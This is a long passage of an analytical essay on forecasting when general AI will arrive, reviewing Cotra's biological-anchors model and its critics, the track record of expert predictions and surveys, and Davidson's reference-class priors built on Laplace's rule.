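These are good reasons to believe that some possible builder could create general intelligence with less computing power than the brain uses. They don't show how much less a machine would need, or whether today's builders know enough to achieve it. A builder with poor methods could need far more than the brain uses.

Yudkowsky also objected to treating new ideas as a steady fall in the compute required. If better algorithms halve it every two or three years, a programmer with the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing. Yudkowsky thought this absurd. According to Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, a modern chess program could match the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing. But a faster computer alone cannot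 bring the 1995 program up to a modern level. The saving from better algorithms therefore depends on the level of performance, and becomes enormous at levels the old methods could hardly reach.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but he defended the estimate as a rough upper limit in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra had estimated the cost of an unusually crude method, training one gigantic network with existing techniques. Karnofsky argued that by the time somebody can afford that, somebody will probably have built transformative AI, either this way or more cheaply. Discovering a better method would only bring the date forward, so the upper limit would still hold.

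Karnofsky also responded to the comparison with watts, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He said he would take seriously a forecast based on power consumption if AI systematically improved as it used more power, machines had become about as capable as insects when they used as much power as insects, and there were no better measure. He thought compute came much closer to meeting these conditions.

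This is a good defence of compute as the scale, because adding compute improves AI systems fairly predictably. It gives less support to the claim that general intelligence begins at the brain's position on that scale. The comparison with insects was meant to support that claim, but it is hard to check. Cotra thought that AlphaStar used about as much compute as a honeybee and was about as impressive, and Alexander wondered by what measure the two could be compared.

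The upper limit holds only if the crude method works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and in 2021 he suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond its level. They kept improving, and in METR's November 2026 tests, Faisal reported, recent models had a time horizon of about a working week. Developers have added other methods, notably reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before they answer. The way these models were developed therefore isn't quite the training run whose computing needs Cotra estimated, but it is close enough to count in Karnofsky's favour.

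However, the limit is very loose. A fifth of the probability lies after 2100, and much of the rest depends on weights that Cotra chose by judgement. Karnofsky's argument also does not justify using 2050 as a best guess, as Cotra did, because an upper limit of 2050 is equally compatible with transformative AI in 2027 and in 2049. Cotra thought her model overestimated the probability of transformative AI in the first few years, when obstacles other than compute would matter most, and underestimated it in the long run, when people would have found other routes. She treated these errors as roughly balanced.

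### What the first six years showed

Cotra's forecast has already proved too slow in an important respect, the improvement of algorithms. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) compares its inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Cotra came close on the growth of spending and the falling price of compute. She left out the increasing length of training runs, but this was a smaller error than her estimate for algorithms. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became 3 times as efficient. Over ten years, the first rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 14, and the second by a factor of 59,000.

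Cotra's main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research found that progress looks much slower when measured on an easy task, and by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy. Christiano's chess figures show the same effect. Cotra should have adjusted the rate upward, since even the unadjusted figure, about 1.7 times a year, would have been too low. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

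With all the inputs combined, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year instead of the expected 3.6. The table shows how long it takes to get from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to each anchor if either rate continues unchanged. (Cotra's own dates are later than those in the middle column because she expected growth to slow after 2025.)

| Anchor | Years after 2020 at 3.6 times a year | Years after 2020 at 10.7 times a year |
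|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 19 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

The faster rate brings every date forward and roughly halves the gap between the first and the last, so the choice of anchor matters less than it did in 2020. Alexander finds that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. The forecaster John Crox put Epoch's measurements into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up research, and its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

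The superforecasters also underestimated how much spending would grow. Hadshar notes that their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which developers had passed by 2023. Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Much the same anchors have thus produced medians of 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2090, mostly because of different assumptions about prices, budgets and algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that Cotra used single numbers for several of these rates of change, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

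Alexander concludes that the approach was sound and that one badly estimated number, the rate of algorithmic progress, made the answer wrong. That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but this rate is how fast the compute required falls as builders learn more, so it is part of the difficulty itself, unlike an ordinary input such as the price of chips. Cotra's largest error was in the area where Yudkowsky had said that nobody knew enough. So far, Yudkowsky has been wrong to expect a change of method too abrupt for any steady rate to describe. Researchers have measured the rate, but only after the progress had happened.

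The other part of the difficulty, the compute required with 2020 methods, remains largely untested. A corrected date of 2030 matches what many people now expect, but no event has confirmed it. Alexander argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and are still not AGI. But that anchor is about how quickly a model gets feedback in training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word might still be able to do a month's work, and Cotra knew researchers who thought this plausible.

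A better test is to compare the anchors with the compute that developers have used. If effective compute has kept growing 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 are equivalent to between 10<sup>29</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than ten times the lifetime median, and AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low. At the same rate, developers will pass the short-horizon median in about 2028 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031. But the conversion to 2020 methods becomes less meaningful as AI advances. Perhaps no amount of compute would have produced a 2026 model with 2020 techniques, just as no computer, however fast, would bring a 1995 chess program up to today's standard.

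## How well experts judge the difficulty of intelligence

Cotra set the weights of her anchors by judgement because she had no way to calculate them. Judgement can be reliable without a formula, as when a chess master glances at a position and sees who is winning. If AI researchers could judge the difficulty of general intelligence in a similar way, we could use their opinions in place of a measurement. They have published such opinions since 1950, so we can check how accurate they were.

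### Turing's sixty programmers

The mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest estimates of the labour required. Turing (1950) described the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and asked how much programming a good player would need. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Turing favoured the low end, thought that most of this storage held visual memories, and would have been surprised if the game took more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day. At that speed, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write

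$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{9}$$

digits, which is enough to fill the storage. Turing concluded that about sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years, or 3,000 worker-years.

He also thought that existing computers were probably fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This comparison left out how many nerve cells work at once. Training GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The computer Turing used in Manchester did fewer than a thousand a second, so the same training would have taken it more than three trillion years.

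The labour estimate failed for a different reason. Dividing the length of a program by the speed of writing gives only the time needed to write the program down once somebody knows what it should be. Turing acknowledged this assumption when he wrote that the estimate held "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". But nobody knew what to write. By 2000 an ordinary home computer could store far more than a billion bits, yet after fifty years of programming no program could play the game well.

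Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. Developers now do something similar when they train a network on text, so he was right about the kind of method that would work. But he greatly underestimated how much education the program would need. He assumed it would take about as much work as educating a human child, whereas GPT-3 needed about 100 lifetimes' worth of text.

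### Easy for people, hard for machines

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much work is involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he thought people find it hard because they are not very good at it. Anyone who judges a task by how much effort it takes a person can therefore overestimate or underestimate how hard it is for a computer.

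In 1966 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned for a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over the summer, ending with a program that could name the objects in a scene. Computers could not do this well for ordinary photographs until neural networks improved sharply in 2012. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow made the opposite mistake in 2022, when he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the proofs in one of his research papers and verifying them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself less than five years later.

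The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, described another mistake, the first-step fallacy. Researchers solve a simple version of a problem and assume that more of the same work will solve the full version. Dreyfus compared them to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. In 1965, when programs could prove simple theorems and play weak chess, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

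Dreyfus's warning is sound, but it doesn't help forecasters recognise which early successes won't lead to further progress. Yudkowsky, for example, suspected that GPT-3 was near the limit of its approach, and couldn't have known beforehand that larger versions would keep improving.

### Ninety-five predictions

The record as a whole is better evidence than a few famous cases, because anyone can pick out bad predictions afterwards. *How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. If a prediction was about slightly weaker or much stronger AI, he used its date unchanged.

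Predictions often differed by fifty years. Just over a third, 34 of the 95, put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. If people predict AI "in twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000, at most one of those predictions can be right. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern as the others. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the theory was wrong.

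Research on expertise gives good reason to expect experts to judge the difficulty of general intelligence poorly. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts the date of human-level AI usually gets no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of the conditions they list clearly favours the forecasters, which is that everyone expects some errors.

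Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that AI experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column Armstrong had read as identifying experts in the public data recorded how people had arrived at their predicted dates, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that a misunderstanding of how he had coded the data had led to the false conclusion.

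Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Predictor | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but people who worked on AGI were twice as likely as AI researchers in general to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the subject because they already thought AGI was close. The correction doesn't make the predictions as a whole reliable, because the dates vary hugely however the people are grouped.

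### How far each subfield had come

Researchers might find it easier to judge the past than the future. Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson asked roughly 15 experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson asked about each subfield as people had conceived it at the start of those twenty years, so that nobody could redefine it to fit what had since gone well.

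Most answers were between 5% and 10%. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation. Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Two experts thought computers had already passed people at constraint satisfaction, finding solutions that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling.

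If a field covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years and never speeds up, it needs another 380 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated all of Hanson's answers this way and got a median of 372 years after 2020. But Grace (2015) had pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that researchers who were simply asked for a date usually said thirty or forty years.

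Part of the explanation is how long people had worked in the field. A larger survey in 2016 asked machine learning researchers how far their area had come since they joined it, and the same calculation gave a median of 36 years after 2020. The figure was 24 years for those with less than ten years' experience and 142 for the eight people with at least twenty. AI Impacts suggested that progress had sped up recently, so longer careers included more of the slow years, or that newcomers were too easily impressed.

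Events since then support the first explanation. In 2016 Henry Kautz told Hanson that language processing had come 10% of the way in twenty years, with a noticeable acceleration in the last five. At a constant rate, the remaining 90% would have taken another 180 years, but language models covered much of it in ten. The researchers had no scale with equal units and a known end, so they were probably reporting how impressed they were by the progress.

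### What the question does to the answer

The medians that Sarma and colleagues cite, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Each person gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the median.

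Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the forecast dates for the two were 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Unlike people asked about tasks, those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles that the other group did not think of.

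Even the format of the question changed the estimates by a factor of two, which suggests they are not very reliable. When people were given a probability and asked for the number of years, they put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away. The estimate rose to 34 years among those who were given a number of years and asked for the probability.

The date for tasks also changed quickly, moving by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Researchers reasonably changed their minds when they saw new evidence, but if one year of progress could move the date so far, the earlier answers contained little information about how much work was left.

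The survey also asked what would happen after machines could do every task. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty. Nobody has had any feedback on this kind of prediction, so there is even less reason to trust it than their predicted dates for human-level AI.

A newer survey shows that there is still little agreement on a date. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of scientists, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026),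 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

This target is easier than the one in the 2023 survey, since it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. AI had also improved a great deal in the meantime, yet the forecast date was slightly later. The two surveys asked different people, and the newer one asked what a majority of the panel would agree on, which may take longer than building the system. An earlier question for the same panel shows how easily a forecast of the panel's opinion can be mistaken for a forecast of AI progress. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”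 survey* (2025) points out, the question asked what percentage of panellists would eventually say that progress had been "rapid", and the institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But the panellists could all expect 23% of the panel to say this and still be sure that progress would not be rapid.

### Forecasts that have come due

Sarma and colleagues note that no forecasts of AGI have resolved, so nobody's accuracy on them can be checked, but some forecasts of narrower abilities can be. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked milestones from the 2016 survey and found that experts had set six dates too early and six too late, mostly by small amounts.

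More recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and by 2025 it could score 38 of their 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July of that year. The same people had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so general scepticism about new technology doesn't explain the error. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued existing trends.

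People with a strong interest in AI did better over a shorter period. At the end of 2024, 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting human-level AI by about 2030, predicted where several measures would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
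| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These are good forecasts, apart from the last two. But people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and disagree by decades about how far those scores are from general intelligence, so a good record of predicting scores doesn't show whose timeline to believe.

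Experts have continued to underestimate AI performance on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert surveyed expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, experts on the same panel predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model on May 8, before that survey had closed.

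The panel had also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 40%. He allowed for Moravec's paradox, since problems that seem very hard to people might be easier for AI, and gave weight to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution might be close. By November 2026, AI had produced proofs for two of the problems, on the flow of fluids and the Riemann hypothesis. The forecasts remain officially open because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

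### How close is a proof that P ≠ NP?

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that needs "grind", meaning a lot of labour and money, from work that needs a new insight. People can estimate grind fairly well, but they rarely try to predict insight. Their two 2012 examples of problems that need insight were the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every possible group. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

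On November 19, 2026, a dinner guest asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things, and woke the next morning to news of the proof, as he recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The next day, OpenAI proved a limit on how fast any method can multiply large tables of numbers. Aaronson had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, which also requires ruling out faster methods. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now felt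 a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

Fortnow had seen the same results when he told readers on December 3 not to expect a proof resolving P versus NP soon. He doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, by people or by machines. A month earlier he had said he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed P versus NP needed new techniques that AI would not find on its own.

They disagree about whether the November proofs are steps towards P ≠ NP or only higher branches of Dreyfus's tree. Neither man's record settles the question. Fortnow was too pessimistic in 2022, but one mistake about AI is weak evidence that he is wrong about this problem. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch has kept track of his own guesses about when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Gasarch (2026), in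 *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls expecting a proof by 2011, which was too early. In January 2026 he expected to wait another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came seven months later.

P versus NP has an exact definition, and Aaronson and Fortnow have both studied it for decades, so their disagreement can't come from vague terms or a lack of expertise. AGI forecasters also disagree, and they have no exact definition to work from. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, at the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Averaging their answers can cancel out individual mistakes, but not uncertainty they all share about a missing insight. If half of a group expects a proof within two years and the other half expects none for fifty, the average is 26 years, though nobody in the group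 has reason to expect one then.

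## Estimating from comparable projects and inventions

People often estimate a project better by asking how long similar projects took than by thinking about its details. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. Team members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how comparable teams had fared, the most experienced member said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

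The expert already knew about the other teams but based the first estimate only on the work ahead. Psychologists call this the inside view, and the comparison with other teams the outside view. Reference class forecasting is a systematic way of taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects (the reference class), finds how their results were distributed, and estimates where the new project probably falls in that distribution.

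### Bridges and ordinary software

Bridges suit this method well. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared estimated with actual costs for 11,011 projects of 23 kinds. The 61 bridges cost 26% more than planned on average, and 21% of them overran by more than half. If engineers estimate that a new bridge will cost $100 million, its owner should expect to pay about $126 million and allow a one-in-five chance of paying more than $150 million. The owner can make this forecast without knowing what will go wrong, because builders have finished many bridges with familiar technology and keep making similar mistakes. Flyvbjerg found that cost estimates for transport projects had not become more accurate in 70 years, so past errors remain a good guide to future ones.

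The method also works for ordinary software, but less well. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, had cost figures for 4,677 computing projects. The median project finished on budget, yet the average one cost 1.8 times its budget because a few went disastrously wrong. The worst began as a $1,500 job and cost $425,000. Among projects that cost more than twice their budget, the share that cost more than *x* times the budget roughly follows

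$$\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}$$

By this formula, 5% of them cost more than 20 times the budget. A company that runs hundreds of projects can predict fairly well how half of them will turn out, but it can't put a sensible limit on the worst. The data also leave out projects that companies cancelled, which in Kahneman's story were 40% of the reference class.

Forecasters should be suspicious when people say that their project has no precedent. According to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), managers tend to see their projects as more unusual than they are, and those who do this perform significantly worse than others. Most projects that are new to their managers use technology that somebody else already understands, but nobody has built general intelligence. Flyvbjerg accepts that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the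 outside view can miss outcomes unlike any earlier ones.

AGI forecasters also lack an initial estimate to correct. The bridge's owner starts with an engineer's estimate and adds 26%, but no engineer can supply a comparable figure for general intelligence, so forecasters have to derive the whole estimate from the reference class.

### Laplace's rule

The most thorough attempt to forecast AGI's arrival this way is Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. (A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering particular evidence.) Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field at a Dartmouth College workshop. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much compute the field has, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person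 should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for problems like this. His own example was someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace's rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the fraction of successes. If every year since 1956 counts as a failed trial, the chance of AGI in the year after *n* failures is

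$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 65 failures, at the end of 2021, this gives 1 in 67, which sounds reasonable. But at the start, when *n* is zero, it gives a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year. The chance of success within ten years is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \cdots \times \frac{10}{11}\right) = \frac{10}{11}$$

or 91%. Hardly any ambitious technology has taken so little work. The result also depends on how finely the forecaster divides up time. With two-year trials the chance of AGI within ten years is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%, though the research is the same.

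### A lower starting chance

Davidson kept the imaginary success but added more imaginary failures. Let *f* be the chance of success on the first trial. If the imaginary record has one success in 1/*f* trials, then after *n* real failures the chance on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{n + 1/f}$$

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. To get the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials, multiply the chances of failure together, as in the ten-year example, and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

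$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1/f - 1}$$

The table applies this to the 65 failed years through 2021 and the 15 years from 2022 through 2036.

| *f* | Years from 1956 to reach a 50% chance | Chance in the next year, after 65 failures | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 1 in 67 | 19% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 165 | 8% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 1 in 365 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1 in 1,065 | 1.4% |

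The failures lower the estimated chance of success much less than one might expect. If *f* is 1/300, 65 years without success reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few failed decades. By this calculation, the long record of failure can't justify a very low probability, though many people argue from it that AGI must be far away. Anyone who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have believed from the start that it would take many centuries.

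The number of imaginary successes determines how quickly the forecaster learns from failure. With one success in 100 imaginary trials, a century of real failures halves the yearly chance, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. With ten successes in 1,000 trials, the same century reduces it only to 1 in 110. Davidson thought the second drop was too small for someone so unsure how hard the problem was.

### Which inventions are comparable

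The estimate now depends on *f*, which Davidson set using several reference classes. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they were all successes. To allow for the failures missing from the list, he assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which makes *f* about 1/300. A more optimistic assumption, a 50% chance within 50 years, makes it about 1/50.

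Inventions that transformed work and society are much rarer. Davidson assumed two in history on the scale expected of AGI, and gave more weight to periods when technology advanced faster. This suggested that *f* should be below 1/130, since the next such invention might not be AGI. Mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, the yearly chance that mathematicians would settle a well-known open problem. This class had the best data, but he thought it the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

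He also checked whether the method gave believable results for other technologies. By his count, scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society, and he expected an average of less than 0.5 of them to succeed within ten years. If *f* were much above 1/100 for all of them, the method would predict too many successes. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

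### Counting researchers and compute

Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. So Davidson also counted every 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same result as it did with calendar years. AI had grown by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers, so each year of AI research counted as roughly two and a half ordinary years.

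Davidson made his estimate at the end of 2020, with 64 failed years behind and 16 to go. These become about 160 and 40, and with *f* at 1/300 the chance by 2036 is

$$\frac{40}{160 + 40 + 300 - 1} \approx 8\%$$

This is double the earlier figure. There are also more failures to count, but the extra chances of success outweigh them when *f* is small.

Davidson's third kind of trial was a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. By the time of GPT-3, the largest run used nearly 18 orders of magnitude more compute than one dollar would have bought in 1956. He expected cheaper compute to add two more orders of magnitude by 2036, and higher spending to add between one and four. When he included estimates based on the brain and evolution, like Cotra's, his central figure was 15%.

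He then combined the three kinds of trial, reserving some weight for the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. He also reduced the weight of any version that implied AGI was likely to be built before 2021.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* for one calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
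| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that serious work began in 2000, not 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

A later starting date raises the estimate because it removes most of the failures. An earlier one makes less difference than the added years suggest. People could be said to have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC, and starting then adds only about 140 to 220 trials if ancient years count for less because technology changed so slowly.

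### The choice of class

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) calls the choice of reference classes one of the most important parts of the method. With calendar years as the trials, raising *f* from 1/3000 to 1/50 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%. Davidson called all his arguments for particular values fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

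AGI is a computer program, a scientific goal and a labour-saving machine, so forecasters could compare it with past examples of any of these. No rule determines which comparison matters for how long AGI will take to build, and more data would not settle the choice. If forecasters average the estimates from the different classes, they will still disagree about how much weight to give each one. They can test a reference class for bridges by checking whether it predicted the cost of later bridges, but they can't test one for AGI until someone builds AGI.

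### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

Nobody at Dartmouth could have built AGI within a year, so the real chance of success on the first trial was close to zero. Yet the formula gives the first year a higher chance of success than any later year. Davidson replied that *f* is better interpreted as describing the whole project. Setting it to 1/300 means a 50% chance of success within 299 years, which people can discuss without imagining AGI in 1957.

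He also tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, so the yearly chance starts near zero, rises for decades and then slowly falls. With the chance of success within the first century unchanged, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%. The unrealistic early years therefore had little effect on the later estimate.

This defence works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. Laplace's generous rule gives a single missing achievement about a 20% chance by 2036. If two independent achievements are missing, the chance of getting both falls to 4%, and with three it falls to 0.8%. If we knew that only one easy part was left, the chance could be far higher than 20%. The chance therefore depends heavily on where AI stands now, which the method leaves out by design.

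### Reading the estimate in 2026

AI progress since 2021 makes this omission hard to accept. With *f* at 1/300, five more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.0% to 2.6%, mainly because less time is left. Davidson's combined estimate falls from 8% to 4.6% if nobody builds AGI by the end of 2025. During the same period, AI models learned to do software tasks that take people a working week, and began to do a substantial share of AI research. The person in isolation, knowing none of this, would conclude that AGI by 2036 had become less likely.

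Some of the inputs are also out of date. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million. Cotra expected spending to reach $1 billion by 2025, and it has grown about that fast, so it has probably passed $100 million already. The rate for mathematical conjectures came from a time when people wrote the proofs. AI has since settled several famous problems within months, so a past rate can quickly become useless when AI takes over the work. AGI forecasts have the same problem because AI now does part of the work of building AI.

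Davidson described the estimate as a starting point to adjust for other evidence, and said it would not be useful where people could measure what fraction of the work was done. Nobody can measure that fraction for AGI, but we know much more than the person in isolation does.

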